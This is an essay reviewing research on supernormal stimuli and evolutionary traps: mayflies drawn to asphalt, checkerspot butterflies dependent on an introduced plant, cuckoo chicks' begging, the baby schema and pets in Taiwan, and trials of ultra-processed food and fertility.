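With an *R* of 4, a mayfly population could lose three-quarters of its females' eggs and persist. With an *R* of 1.5 it could lose a third, and with an *R* of 1.1 only about 9 per cent. The same road could therefore be a nuisance to a population in a clean river but wipe out one in a polluted river, although the females make the same mistake in both.

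When animals prefer bad sites that can fill up, as nesting sites do, a larger share of the population ends up in them as the population shrinks. Suppose 1,000 birds prefer a dangerous field that has room for only 200 of them. A fifth of the birds nest there and the rest are safe. If the population falls to 250, the field still fills with 200 birds, now four-fifths of the total, and a trap the population could once tolerate may wipe it out.

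Finally, *Introduced species as evolutionary traps* (2005) discusses how native species can adjust through learning or evolution. An animal can learn only if it survives its mistake and notices the result. A female mayfly never sees her eggs fail and soon dies, so she has no chance to learn. A population can adjust by evolving only if some individuals already choose better and pass the tendency on, and if it lasts for enough generations.

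*The Invasive Plant, Alliaria petiolata, Is an Ecological Trap* (2025) found that a native North American butterfly, *Anthocharis midea*, lays eggs on garlic mustard, a plant from Europe, and sometimes prefers it, even though its caterpillars cannot survive there. The trap is severe, but its long-term effect on the butterfly's populations is unknown.

### A good choice that ended in extinction

Evolution can also create a trap. In *Lethal trap created by adaptive evolutionary response*, Singer and Parmesan (2018) followed a population of Edith's checkerspot butterfly at Schneider's Meadow in Carson City, Nevada. Its caterpillars traditionally ate *Collinsia*, a small native plant that dies early in the summer. Females that fed longer as caterpillars in spring produced more eggs but laid them later, so more of their young starved when the plants died.

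Cattle ranching introduced a European weed, the plantain *Plantago lanceolata*, which stays edible for much longer. Caterpillars developed about 17 per cent more slowly on it, but more of them survived from the start. *Butterflies embrace maladaptation and raise fitness in colonizing novel host* (Singer and Parmesan, 2019) reports that about a fifth of females originally accepted plantain readily, though none preferred it. Host preference was heritable. Females that laid on plantain left more surviving young, and over the following decades the population came to depend entirely on it.

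In 1993 the researchers warned that adapting to human practices could leave the insects dependent on those practices, as Cosmos' *A rancher dies, and butterflies lose the farm* recounts. The cattle left the meadow in 2005. Grass then grew up around the plantain and cooled the ground for the caterpillars, which need warmth. Singer dates the extinction to 2007–8 in *A poison'd chalice tale*, his own account of the work. *Collinsia* was still growing in drier spots that the grass had not affected, and Singer and Parmesan conclude that the population could have survived if some butterflies had kept using *Collinsia*. In 2013 and 2014, butterflies that fed only on *Collinsia* recolonised the meadow from elsewhere.

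For decades, the butterflies' preference for plantain matched what was best for their young, so plantain was not a supernormal stimulus. The problem was that natural selection eliminated their preference for the alternative, because plantain was better.

A second population of the same species, at Rabbit Meadow in California, kept its usual host plant, a lousewort, as an alternative. From about 1967, loggers cleared patches of forest there, which killed the lousewort in those patches and made a local *Collinsia* live longer. Butterflies colonised the clearings and did well, but they kept laying eggs on ageing plants, a habit suited to lousewort. As the clearings changed, the share of caterpillar groups that died because their plant died rose from 12 per cent in the mid-1980s to 61 per cent in 2002–3. The butterflies disappeared from the clearings, but those in the uncut forest, which had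 never stopped using lousewort, survived.

Taylor's checkerspot, a critically endangered butterfly of the Pacific Northwest, now faces a similar danger. Severns and Guzman-Martinez (2021), in *Plant Pathogen Invasion Modifies the Eco-Evolutionary Host Plant Interactions*, describe how the butterfly came to depend on the same plantain more than a century ago. Since the mid-2000s, a European plant disease has killed the leaves in winter, leaving them dead for about 60 days of the caterpillars' feeding period.

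### What one cue can do

Whether the male beetle wants a female or just something brown and shiny, his mistake is recoverable, because he can try again if he escapes the bottle and other males are also searching. A female mayfly that has emerged, mated, flown to a suitable place and produced thousands of healthy eggs loses all of them if a false cue leads her to lay them on asphalt.

This is awkward for the local-exploitation reading, which relies on the rest of an animal's behaviour staying intact. Nearly all of the mayfly's behaviour does stay intact, and she still has no descendants. Even if a product exploits only one appetite among many, defenders of that reading still need to show that the appetite does not control a step that reproduction depends on, or that people can notice the loss and make up for it in time.

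The mayfly is weaker evidence for the proxy reading than her losses suggest. She cannot tell asphalt from water, so her choice doesn't show that she would follow polarised light away from water if she could tell them apart. The scale of the loss also depends on how often a female breeds, because an animal that breeds over many years may lose a season to a false cue and still raise young, while one that breeds once has no second chance.

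The checkerspots also bear on Cannell's argument that the size of the human population is evidence that evolution's design works. A count at Schneider's Meadow shortly before 2005 would probably have shown a thriving population whose preferences served it well, but would not have shown that the population had lost the ability to live on anything else.

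## Cuckoo chicks, baby faces and pets

A pair of reed warblers that raises a common cuckoo loses its whole brood, much as a mayfly loses the eggs she lays on asphalt. But unlike asphalt, cuckoos evolve, since those that deceive warblers better leave more young. Warblers that are harder to deceive also leave more young.

About one bird species in a hundred lays its eggs in the nests of other species and leaves the hosts to raise the chicks. Because these chicks are not related to the adults that feed them, they may beg less or more honestly than other chicks do (Dearborn and Lichtenstein, 2002). A female common cuckoo takes one egg from a nest, lays her own in its place and leaves within ten seconds. Her chick usually hatches first and, while still blind and naked, pushes any other eggs and chicks out of the nest. The hosts feed it for about twenty days in the nest and another two weeks outside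 it, by which time it weighs several times as much as they do.

### How one chick gets a brood's share of food

Warblers bring a lone cuckoo chick about as much food as they bring a whole brood of their own. Many biologists supposed that the chick's size and wide red mouth acted as a supernormal stimulus. In *Nestling cuckoos, Cuculus canorus, exploit hosts with begging calls*, Davies, Kilner and Noble (1998) tested the effect of size by replacing warbler broods with a single blackbird or song thrush chick as heavy as a cuckoo. The warblers fed these chicks less than they fed a cuckoo, so size alone did not explain the cuckoo's success.

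The team then studied the calls. A single warbler chick called about 0.3 times a second, a whole warbler brood 3.6 times and a cuckoo chick 5.6 times. When a loudspeaker beside the nest played the calls of a cuckoo or a warbler brood, warblers fed a blackbird or thrush chick as much as they would feed a cuckoo. As a check, the team played calls to warblers with normal broods. These parents brought more food when they heard cuckoo or brood calls, but not when they heard the calls of a single warbler chick.

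In follow-up work, the same group found that warblers judge their brood's hunger from both the open mouths they see and the calls they hear. A cuckoo shows only one mouth, but its rapid calling makes up for the missing ones. Mouth colour seems to matter little. When researchers reddened the mouths of young robins, dunnocks and reed warblers, the parents gave those chicks no more food than their nestmates.

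Grim and Honza (2001), in *Does supernormal stimulus influence parental behaviour of the cuckoo's host?*, concluded that selection has adjusted the warblers' care to the needs of an average-sized brood. Consistent with this, Davies (1999), in *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts*, observed that warblers can work harder for a while if their brood is enlarged, yet they bring a cuckoo no more food than an average brood receives. The cuckoo therefore draws a stronger response than one warbler chick would, but no stronger than the brood its calls imitate would. Its calling rate is exaggerated, but the overall effect is closer to imitation than to a supernormal stimulus. Davies suggests that the chick may gain nothing by driving its hosts to a pace they cannot keep up, because it depends on them for about five weeks.

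A signal that works on one host may fail on another. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, played recordings for an hour at a time beside the nests of barn swallows in north-eastern China, where cuckoos rarely lay in swallows' nests. They expected cuckoo calls to make the parents bring more food, but fathers fed their young less often during cuckoo calls than during silence or the calls of swallow chicks. Mothers also fed less, but only when they heard cuckoos raised by reed warblers. The cuckoo recordings were a few decibels quieter than the swallow recordings, but that cannot explain why fathers fed less than they did in silence.

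Some cuckoo chicks adjust their calls to the nest they are in. Newly hatched Horsfield's bronze-cuckoos sound like the chicks of their usual host, the superb fairy-wren. According to the review *Re-evaluating vocal production learning in non-oscine birds*, when researchers moved cuckoo chicks to the nests of buff-rumped thornbills, their calls changed over the following days until they closely resembled those of young thornbills.

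### When it pays a host to resist

Warblers can defend themselves by throwing out the cuckoo's egg, but it looks like their own eggs, so they sometimes throw out one of their own instead. Davies and his colleagues estimated how many of its own eggs a warbler has left, on average, if it tries to throw out the cuckoo's egg and if it accepts every egg.

| Warbler's policy | No cuckoo egg in the nest | Cuckoo egg in the nest |
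|---|---|---|
| Accept every egg | 4 | 0 |
| Try to reject the odd one | 3.6 | 1.75 |

Rejecting costs 0.4 eggs in a nest without a cuckoo egg and saves 1.75 in a nest with one. If cuckoos lay in a share *p* of nests, rejecting pays when

1.75*p* > 0.4(1 − *p*)

which means when *p* is above about 19 per cent. Across Britain, cuckoos lay in only about 6 per cent of reed warbler nests, so most warblers do better to accept a well-matched egg, and most of them do.

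Warblers also respond to the local risk. They rejected 3 per cent of well-matched model eggs, but 56 per cent when researchers put a stuffed cuckoo on the nest. At Wicken Fen in Cambridgeshire, the share of nests with a cuckoo egg fell from 22 per cent in 1985 to between 2 and 6 per cent in the mid-1990s. Over the same period, the share of nests where warblers rejected a badly matched egg fell from 75 to 25 per cent. Davies thinks rejection fell too fast for genetic change to explain it, which suggests that individual warblers were adjusting their behaviour.

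The same birds that reject odd eggs will feed any chick in their nest. Davies reports the zoologist Arnon Lotem's explanation. If warblers learned what their chicks look like from their first brood, a pair whose first brood was a cuckoo would learn the wrong chick and reject its own young ever afterwards. A pair that accepts every chick loses only the broods that cuckoos parasitise, whereas a pair that learned the wrong chick could lose every later brood. Grim (2006) adds that rejecting eggs may itself slow the evolution of a defence against chicks, because hosts that throw out most cuckoo eggs seldom meet a cuckoo chick.

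Warblers have one defence at the chick stage, and it doesn't require them to recognise a cuckoo. Grim noticed that some pairs abandoned a cuckoo chick before it could fly, and proposed that warblers stop caring for any brood that needs feeding for much longer than their own young would. He tested this by moving chicks between nests to change how long the parents had to care for a brood. The length of care predicted desertion, but the parents' workload did not.

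A parasite that exaggerates too much could also reveal itself. Øistein Holen and colleagues modelled this in *Parasites and supernormal manipulation* (2001). If cuckoo chicks beg more intensely than almost any genuine brood, hosts can identify them by that intensity. The model predicts that hosts will tolerate begging only below a threshold, and that strongly exaggerated begging can last only where parasites are rare.

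A simplified example shows why the rarity of cuckoos matters. Suppose a pair raises three young if it feeds a genuine brood, none if it feeds a cuckoo, and on average half a chick if it abandons the nest and starts again. It should abandon any nest where the chance that the brood is genuine is below one in six. In 1,000 nests with 50 cuckoos, hosts do better to abandon nests with cuckoo-like begging if fewer than 10 of the 950 genuine broods, or about 1 per cent, beg as intensely as the cuckoos. With 200 cuckoos, the threshold rises to 40 of 800, or 5 per cent. Cuckoos in the second population must therefore beg less intensely to stay hidden among genuine broods.

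A company that improves a product resembles the cuckoo but can work much faster. Common cuckoos improve mainly through selection over many generations, while a firm can change a recipe, see within weeks whether it sells better and change it again. The bronze-cuckoo chick that alters its call in the nest is a closer parallel. Human generations take twenty-five years or more, so customers have no chance of evolving resistance to a product that changes every year.

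Customers have defences that act within a lifetime, including experience, advice and law, and the warblers at Wicken Fen show that an animal can also adjust its resistance without genetic change. But people can find out what a stimulus really is, while a warbler that has raised a cuckoo gives no sign of having learned from it. As with the gull and its giant egg, the warbler's mistake is poor evidence of what it wants.

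A warbler pair that raises a cuckoo loses every egg in its nest, a larger and better-measured loss than in most other animal cases. The effect on the pair's breeding for the year depends on the length of the season. Davies cites work on the splendid fairy-wren in Australia, where breeding seasons can last five months. A pair that raises a cuckoo first still has time to raise as many young over the season as a pair that escaped the cuckoo.

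### The face of a baby

In 1943 the Austrian ethologist Konrad Lorenz proposed that a set of infant features, including a large head, a high forehead, big eyes and round cheeks, prompts adults to provide care. He called the set the baby schema. Puppies, kittens and many dolls have some of the same features.

Melanie Glocker and colleagues tested the idea in 2009 by altering photographs of real infants. They made one version of each face rounder, with a higher forehead, and another narrower, with a lower forehead. Students rated the rounder versions cuter than the originals or the narrower versions, and said they felt more motivated to look after those babies. In a second study, of women who had never had children, the rounder faces produced more activity in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the brain involved in reward.

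These experiments identify the cue well, because the team changed the facial features and kept the rest of each photograph the same. They are weaker evidence that the cue is supernormal, because the altered faces still looked like ordinary babies. The students also said only that they would like to care for the babies, without having to do so.

It is also hard to explain falling birth rates by the baby schema, because the schema makes adults care for a baby who already exists. For most of human history, sex led to babies whether or not adults found infants cute, so the response could evolve without motivating conception. With contraception, couples can decide whether to have a child, and the prospect of having someone to care for is one reason they do. A pet that satisfied the wish to care for someone might therefore affect births today, though it would have had little effect in the past.

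### Do pets take the place of children?

De Pacina's *Pet dogs and cats outnumber newborns in Taiwan* reports that owners registered 232,196 dogs and cats in Taiwan in 2023, while 135,571 babies were born there. Commentators elsewhere have concluded that pets are replacing children, and Pope Francis complained of this in 2022. But pet registrations could outnumber births even if the two were unrelated.

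In the working paper *Cats, Dogs, and Babies*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) linked Taiwan's pet registry to tax records for 23 million people between 2009 and 2020. They matched each pet owner with a non-owner of the same age and sex, and found small differences in the share who had children. About 67 per cent of dog owners had a child, compared with 66 per cent of their matches. For cat owners the figures were 45 and 48 per cent.

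The team then followed people over time and found that, after getting a dog, they were about 33 per cent more likely to have a baby than people who got a dog in a later year. The increase was among people who had no children before. Births among existing parents did not rise and may have fallen slightly. Chen and colleagues think many couples use a dog as practice for a child, and cite a survey in which owners commonly gave this as a reason for getting one. The San Juan Daily Star reported the finding as evidence that pets were preceding babies rather than replacing them.

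Comparing people who get a dog with people who get one later removes some of the selection problem, because everyone in the comparison eventually gets a dog. Timing is still a problem, because a couple who move in together, marry and find a bigger home may get a dog and then have a baby they would have had anyway. Chen and colleagues say that this part of their work is descriptive. Their marriage data are a reason for caution, since people who were about to get a dog already differed from the comparison group in marriage rates well before the dog arrived.

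The paper's stronger evidence comes from cash bonuses for newborns, which Taiwanese counties introduced or raised at different times. In the first year after an increase, the share of people getting a new dog rose by roughly a fifth, from 0.33 to about 0.40 per cent. The effect faded within a few years. The abstract says dog adoption rose following births, but births reduced dog adoption in the same data, and the bonuses had only a small effect on births. The extra dogs therefore presumably went to couples planning a child, though the registry doesn't record people's plans.

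From this result and the shares of household spending on dogs and children, Chen and colleagues calculated that making dogs 10 per cent cheaper would raise births by about 2 per cent. Nobody observed a fall in the price of dogs, so the figure depends on an economic theory of how households spend money. Even at face value, they write, promoting pets is unlikely to solve Taiwan's low fertility. (In 2023 a hopeful for the presidency had proposed giving expectant parents a pet.)

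Other research points in both directions. An American study from 2007 concluded that pets tend to replace children in the early years of a family and go together with them later. Chen and colleagues describe the psychological evidence as mixed, citing, among other work, a 2025 paper by Laura Gillet and Enikő Kubinyi on dogs in a childlike role. Chen and colleagues also found that people were more likely to get a dog after the death of a spouse or child. In those cases a dog may well fill part of the gap, but mostly when the owner is too old for the dog to affect how many children they have.

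These findings count against the idea that dogs generally replace babies, because if they did, births should fall after an adoption. The findings don't rule out that a minority of people settle for a pet instead of a child, and twelve years of records don't show how many children the younger owners will eventually have. The registry also misses about 30% of dogs and 40% of cats.

In a trial in Western Australia, schools chosen at random lent teenage girls an electronic baby that cried and needed feeding, in the hope of discouraging early pregnancy. The results, published in 2016, showed that the programme did not reduce births. About 8 per cent of the girls in those schools had given birth by the age of twenty, compared with 4 per cent in the other schools. The girls had the doll only for a weekend, which is far from a lasting substitute for a child, and some of the births may only have happened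 earlier than they otherwise would have. Still, random assignment deals with selection bias better than any of the research on pets does.

### Artificial children

Yudkowsky ends *Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization* with a story that he calls fictional evidence. In Simon Funk's online novel *After Life*, the human species is exterminated using artificial children who are cuter, sweeter and more fun to raise than real ones. Yudkowsky wonders whether birth rates fall in rich countries because the market keeps supplying more tempting alternatives to children, while changing nappies becomes no more appealing. AI companions, discussed in later sections, raise a similar worry about partners.

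One reader objected that many parents want to continue their family line. Another replied that an artificial child built to look like its parents might satisfy that wish. They disagree about whether people want descendants or only the experiences that descendants provide, and no pet or doll yet imitates a child closely enough to settle the question.

Showing that a product replaces children would require a randomised trial, like the one used to test the Australian dolls. Suppose a government subsidised artificial children and chose the recipients by lottery. If the winners had said beforehand that they wanted a family, but ended their fertile years with fewer children than the losers, the product would be replacing children. If the gap closed by the age of forty-five, the product would only have delayed births. The proxy reading would gain most support if the gap widened as the products became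 more lifelike, and if buyers chose the product even when they knew exactly what they were giving up.

Even that would fall short of extinction. Suppose nine couples in ten chose artificial children and had none of their own, while the tenth had three. The next generation would be 15 per cent as large. If all its members shared their parents' indifference to the product, the population would then grow by half each generation and recover in about five more. If only half did, the number of resistant people would fall by a quarter each generation, and the decline would continue. To prevent this, resistance would have to pass to at least two-thirds of the children and persist as the makers kept improving the product.

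## Processed food

Shops everywhere sell food that manufacturers have designed to be hard to stop eating, and researchers have tested it in controlled trials. Most of these trials use the NOVA scheme, which sorts foods into four groups by how far industry has processed them. The first group includes fresh fruit, eggs and plain yoghurt. The last group, ultra-processed food, consists of industrial formulations of food extracts and additives, such as soft drinks, sweets, breakfast cereals and mass-produced bread. Ultra-processed food supplies more than half of the calories that people eat in Britain and the United States.

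The cue in processed food would have to be something people can detect, such as sweetness or texture. Processing is not itself a cue, because people cannot taste how many steps it involved.

### Five hundred extra kilocalories a day

*Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain* (Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues, 2019) reports a study of twenty adults who stayed in an American research hospital for 28 days. Each participant spent two weeks on an ultra-processed diet and two weeks on an unprocessed one, in random order. The researchers offered them about twice as much food as they needed and told them to eat as much or as little as they liked. The meals offered in the two diets were closely matched in energy, sugar, fat, fibre and salt.

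People ate 508 more kilocalories a day on the ultra-processed diet than on the unprocessed diet. They gained 0.9 kg on the ultra-processed diet and lost 0.9 kg on the unprocessed one. Body fat stores about 7,700 kilocalories per kilogram, so the extra calories should add about 0.9 kg of fat over two weeks. This is close to the difference of about 0.7 kg in fat that scans showed between the two diets. Hall and colleagues suggest that much of the remaining weight difference was water, because people also ate more salt on the ultra-processed diet.

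The excess did not appear on the one day each week that participants spent in a sealed room that measured their energy use. On those days they ate a fixed menu served at no other time, and consumed about 2,650 kilocalories on the ultra-processed diet and 2,630 on the unprocessed one. The effect may therefore depend on the particular foods served or on where people eat them.

### Which cue is exaggerated

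Hall's participants ate about as much sugar on the unprocessed diet (97 grams a day) as on the ultra-processed one (93 grams), which counts against sweetness as the explanation for overeating. They rated the ultra-processed meals only about 5 points more pleasant on a 100-point scale, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

These results support a caution that philosophers have raised about this standard example. They suggest that people may overeat sugary and fatty food because of how appetite is controlled, not because they prefer food that is sweeter or fatter than natural food. If a food makes people overeat because it doesn't fill them up in time, but they would have been just as happy with a stew, it is not a supernormal stimulus.

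Energy density, the energy in each gram of food, could have this effect. Hall's two sets of meals had the same energy density only because the ultra-processed ones came with drinks containing dissolved fibre supplements, and drinks do little to fill people up. Without the drinks, the ultra-processed meals had 1.96 kilocalories per gram and the unprocessed meals 1.06. A person who always stopped after half a kilogram of solid food would eat about 980 kilocalories from the ultra-processed meals and 530 from the unprocessed ones. For this person, a full stomach would no longer indicate how much energy a meal contained, as it once did.

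*Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake*, a re-analysis of Hall's data by the Bristol psychologist Jeffrey Brunstrom and colleagues, found that participants' unprocessed meals were 57 per cent heavier than their ultra-processed ones because they ate large amounts of fruit and vegetables. Another re-analysis of the same meals, *Time to revisit the passive overconsumption hypothesis*, reports that people respond to the calories in energy-rich meals. They seem to eat less when food is dense, but not by enough to offset the extra calories.

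Eating speed is another possible explanation for overeating ultra-processed food. Hall's participants took in 17 more kilocalories a minute during ultra-processed meals, perhaps because soft food needs little chewing, and the people whose speed increased most also tended to overeat most. Forde, Heuven and colleagues (2025) tested speed more directly in *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets*. They gave 41 people two ultra-processed diets for two weeks each, one with textures that people eat slowly and one with textures they eat quickly. Eating rate affected energy intake throughout. Both diets were ultra-processed, so processing alone cannot explain the difference in intake.

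Protein may also contribute. Hall's participants ate almost exactly the same amount of protein on both diets, as they would if people tend to eat until they have had enough protein. Protein supplied 14 per cent of the energy in the ultra-processed diet and 15.6 per cent in the other. To get the same amount of protein from the ultra-processed diet, a person would have to eat about 11 per cent more, or about 280 kilocalories on top of 2,500. Hall and colleagues estimate that this could explain at most about half of the excess. They also wonder why participants didn't choose the foods richest in protein.

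The strongest evidence for a supernormal stimulus in the strict sense comes from foods that combine fat and carbohydrate. Few natural foods contain a lot of both, although breast milk does. In *Supra-Additive Effects of Combining Fat and Carbohydrate on Food Reward*, DiFeliceantonio and colleagues (2018) scanned people's brains while they bid in an auction for snacks. People bid more for snacks that combined fat and carbohydrate than for fatty or starchy snacks that they liked equally well and that had the same energy content. Brain areas involved in reward also responded more to the combination. Tinbergen measured responses by counting pecks, and by that standard a higher bid counts as a stronger response even if people don't say they like the food more.

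Later work has narrowed the finding. Perszyk, Hutelin and colleagues (2021), in *Fat and Carbohydrate Interact to Potentiate Food Reward in Healthy Weight*, ran the auction in the United States with thirty people of healthy weight and thirty who were overweight or obese. The healthy-weight group bid more for the combination than for carbohydrate, but not reliably more than for fat. Among the heavier participants, bids did not differ significantly by type of snack. Perszyk and colleagues had suggested beforehand that a poor diet might dull the body's signals about nutrients, which would fit this result. But if heavier people don't value the combination more, it cannot easily explain why they overeat now.

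Animal experiments give clearer evidence that combining fat and carbohydrate increases intake. In *Snack food intake in ad libitum fed rats*, rats ate as much of a fat and carbohydrate mixture as of potato chips, but less of either ingredient alone. Labels and prices, which can affect people's bids, don't influence rats' choices.

The philosophers' caution therefore holds for much of the overeating in Hall's trial, which density, texture and protein can explain without any exaggerated taste. Combining fat and carbohydrate probably makes food more attractive, at least to some people. Part of the disagreement comes from different ways of measuring palatability. *From scarcity to ultra-processed foods*, a conceptual paper, notes that some researchers ask people how much they enjoy a food, whereas others calculate palatability from ingredients such as fat and sugar. A food can therefore score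 high on the second measure even if people enjoy it only moderately.

### Do other trials agree?

Trials usually find that people weigh more after an ultra-processed diet than after a less processed one, though they don't always gain weight on the ultra-processed diet.

| Trial | People | Time on each diet | Weight on ultra-processed diet | Weight on less processed diet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall and colleagues, United States | 20 | 2 weeks | Gained 0.9 kg | Lost 0.9 kg |
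| Hamano and colleagues, Japan | 9 men | 1 week | Gained 1.1 kg more than on the other diet | Gained |
| Preston and colleagues, 2025 | 43 men | 3 weeks | No significant change | Lost weight |
| Dicken and colleagues, England | 55 | 8 weeks | Lost 1.05 per cent | Lost 2.06 per cent |

In the Japanese trial, the men ate about 814 kilocalories a day more on the ultra-processed diet. *Interpreting ultraprocessed food trial evidence*, a review of these experiments, points out that the men knew which diet they were on and that the diets also differed in fibre.

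The English trial, UPDATE, lasted longest and came closest to ordinary life. Dicken, Jassil and colleagues (2025), in *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines*, recruited overweight or obese hospital staff who already got about two-thirds of their energy from ultra-processed food. The team delivered all the participants' meals to their homes and told them to eat as much as they liked. Both diets followed British healthy-eating guidance, so the ultra-processed one relied on products such as reformulated ready meals and breakfast cereals.

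People lost weight on both diets, though about twice as much on the minimally processed one. They also reported better control of their cravings on that diet, but rated its flavours and tastes lower. Of the twelve people who withdrew, ten did so on the minimally processed diet and two during the break after it. Perhaps people found it harder to give up the tastier food, but they also rated the delivery and preparation of the minimally processed meals lower, so some may have left because of the extra work. The weight loss on the ultra-processed diet shows that a manufacturer's recipe matters as much as the food's category.

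Where researchers have matched the diets most closely, the effects on eating have been less clear. Researchers at Virginia Tech fed 27 people aged 18 to 25 two diets, one ultra-processed and one not, matched on 22 characteristics. Participants ate each diet for two weeks, with just enough energy to keep their weight stable, and were then offered a buffet breakfast. The group as a whole ate no more after the ultra-processed diet. Those aged 18 to 21 did eat more, but they were a subgroup of an already small trial. SciTechDaily's headline, *Ultra-Processed Foods May Be Rewiring Young Americans To Overeat*, is much stronger than these results.

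In 2026, another Virginia Tech team published a comparison of two 300-kilocalorie meals with almost identical nutrients. Thirty-two adults ate both meals on separate days in a sealed chamber, according to Food Ingredients First's *Ultra-processed meals raise insulin despite matched nutrients, study suggests*. They released more insulin and burned less carbohydrate after the ultra-processed meal, which included turkey slices, instant mashed potato and a cookie, than after a meal of egg, banana, cheese and dried cranberries. The team did not measure whether this made anyone eat more later, and the two meals contained different kinds of protein.

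### Does a milkshake act like a drug?

Popular accounts often say that junk food triggers a surge of dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward, much as addictive drugs do. If so, food engineers would have found a very powerful cue. *Brain dopamine responses to ultra-processed milkshakes are highly variable* (Darcey, Guo and colleagues, 2024; published in *Cell Metabolism* in 2025) tested this with the scanning method that researchers use for drugs. Participants received an injection of a radioactive tracer that attaches to dopamine receptors. Dopamine released by the brain competes with the tracer for these receptors, so less of the tracer binds.

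Fifty adults had a brain scan after fasting overnight and another starting half an hour after they began drinking a milkshake high in fat and sugar. Average binding of the tracer to dopamine receptors, which falls when dopamine is released, was 2.9 in both scans. Stimulant drugs typically reduce it by 10 to 20 per cent and nicotine by about 5 per cent. Body fat did not reliably predict the change in binding.

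Darcey and colleagues think the milkshake probably caused a dopamine release too small for the scanner to detect. Individual responses varied widely. People whose tracer binding fell rated the milkshake more pleasant (73 out of 100, against 48 for the others), and people with larger responses tended to eat more cookies at a later buffet. The team had not planned these comparisons, so they are only suggestive.

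Others dispute the finding. Carnell, Steele and colleagues (2023), in *Milkshake Acutely Stimulates Dopamine Release in Ventral and Dorsal Striatum*, had reported dopamine release after a milkshake in a small pilot study. Avena, Gold and Gearhardt (2025) argued in a letter, *Missed signals*, that this kind of scan may fail to capture how addictive ultra-processed food can be. The scans would also miss a brief response to the taste itself, because the second one began after people had finished drinking. But the disputed finding does count against the claim that a milkshake floods the brain with dopamine as cocaine does.

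### From the tastiest food to fewer children

In the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares assert that eating only the tastiest foods will now make it harder to find a mate and have children. This is hard to test literally because almost nobody eats that way. Weight gain is the most likely way for such a diet to have this effect, and researchers have studied whether people who weigh more have fewer children.

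In the United States, obese people often have fewer children. A systematic review, *Association between childhood obesity and infertility in later life*, describes a study by Jokela and colleagues that followed Americans from 1981, when they were 17 to 24, until 2004. Obese women were less likely to have any children. Obese men were less likely to have a first or a second child, but about as likely as men of normal weight to have a third or fourth.

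The same review reports work by Frisco and colleagues on American women who entered adulthood in the 1980s. In the earlier of two groups, the odds of a first birth between the early twenties and the early forties were 5.9 per cent lower for each increase in body mass index (BMI, weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres). If each increase means one point of BMI and the rate holds across the range, a ten-point difference would cut the odds by about 46 per cent, lowering an 80 per cent chance of a first birth to about 69 per cent.

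Marriage seems to explain much of the pattern among men. In *An optimal growth pattern during pregnancy and early childhood*, Finnish men who had been heavier at 14 had fewer children on average, but the link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers took marital status into account. This doesn't contradict Yudkowsky and Soares, because difficulty in finding a partner is the path they describe. But it does make the cause uncertain, since poverty, illness or depression, rather than food, could make a person both heavier and less likely to marry.

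Biology may matter more among women, since obesity can disrupt ovulation. In *BMI in childhood and adolescence is associated with impaired reproductive function*, Laru, Nedelec and colleagues (2021) followed Finnish women from birth to age fifty. According to the study of the men, overweight girls in the same cohort were more likely to remain childless.

Having children can also cause weight gain. Bakhshi, Eshraghian and colleagues (2008), in *The positive association between number of children and obesity*, studied 1,364 Iranian couples and estimated that each additional child was associated with 5 to 34 per cent higher odds of obesity. Surveys that weigh people in middle age therefore cannot easily separate the effect of weight on fertility from the effect of having children on weight. Studies that measure weight in adolescence avoid this problem.

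Estimates do not clearly show natural selection against heavier people. In 2010, Sean Byars, Stephen Stearns and colleagues used the Framingham Heart Study in Massachusetts to estimate how selection was acting on women, and projected that the women's descendants would become slightly shorter and stouter. Many of these women joined the study after having children, so childbearing may have caused some of the extra weight of those with more children.

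Having children does not change a person's genes, so genetic data avoid that difficulty. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui (2022), in *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans*, examined 33 polygenic scores in 409,629 British people. A polygenic score helps predict a trait by adding up many small genetic differences. Scores that predicted better health, more education and higher earnings also predicted fewer children. Whatever is reducing family size in Britain therefore does not mainly affect people whose genes incline them to poor health.

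### Hormones, sperm and length of life

Food might also reduce fertility without making anyone fat. Preston and colleagues fed 43 healthy men aged 20 to 35 an ultra-processed and an unprocessed diet for three weeks each, with a twelve-week break between them. Half the men also received 500 extra kilocalories a day. According to the review *Ultra-processed food intake and male reproductive function*, the ultra-processed diet lowered the men's follicle-stimulating hormone, which helps drive sperm production. Their sperm also tended to move less well, but this result was not conclusive.

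Two reviews describe the same trial's weight results differently. The review of male reproduction reports that the ultra-processed diet increased weight compared with the unprocessed one. *A Critical Review of the Science on “Highly” Processed Food Intake* explains that the men lost weight on the unprocessed diet and that their weight did not change significantly on the ultra-processed one. Both statements can be true, but the first is easy to misread as evidence of weight gain.

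A drop in a hormone over three weeks does not show that men will have fewer children. Men take longer than that, more than two months, to produce sperm, and Preston and colleagues did not follow anyone who was trying for a baby. *Consumption of Ultra-Processed Foods and Semen Quality in Healthy Young Men*, an observational study of 126 young Italian men, found lower sperm concentration and movement in those who ate more ultra-processed food, but these men may also have differed in other habits that affect sperm.

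The evidence of harm to health is much stronger. In 2009, the Prospective Studies Collaboration pooled data from about 900,000 adults and estimated that a BMI of 30 to 35 shortens life by two to four years, and a BMI of 40 to 45 by eight to ten. Most of those years are lost after people have finished having children. Survival in later life still has some effect on fitness, because grandparents can help raise grandchildren, but dying at 74 instead of 77 reduces a person's fitness much less than having no children at 30.

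### Diets and drugs

Many people try to resist their appetites. In a survey from 2013 to 2016, about half of American adults said they had tried to lose weight in the previous year. But a 2001 meta-analysis of 29 American weight-loss programmes found that, after five years, participants had regained more than three-quarters of the weight they had lost.

One reason is that appetite rises as weight falls. In 2016 David Polidori, Kevin Hall (who led the 2019 trial) and two colleagues used data from a drug trial to estimate that appetite increases by about 100 kilocalories a day for each kilogram lost. Someone who has lost 5 kg would want about 500 more kilocalories a day, roughly the excess that Hall found on the ultra-processed diet. Dieters face this extra hunger whatever they eat, which again suggests that appetite control is a large part of the problem.

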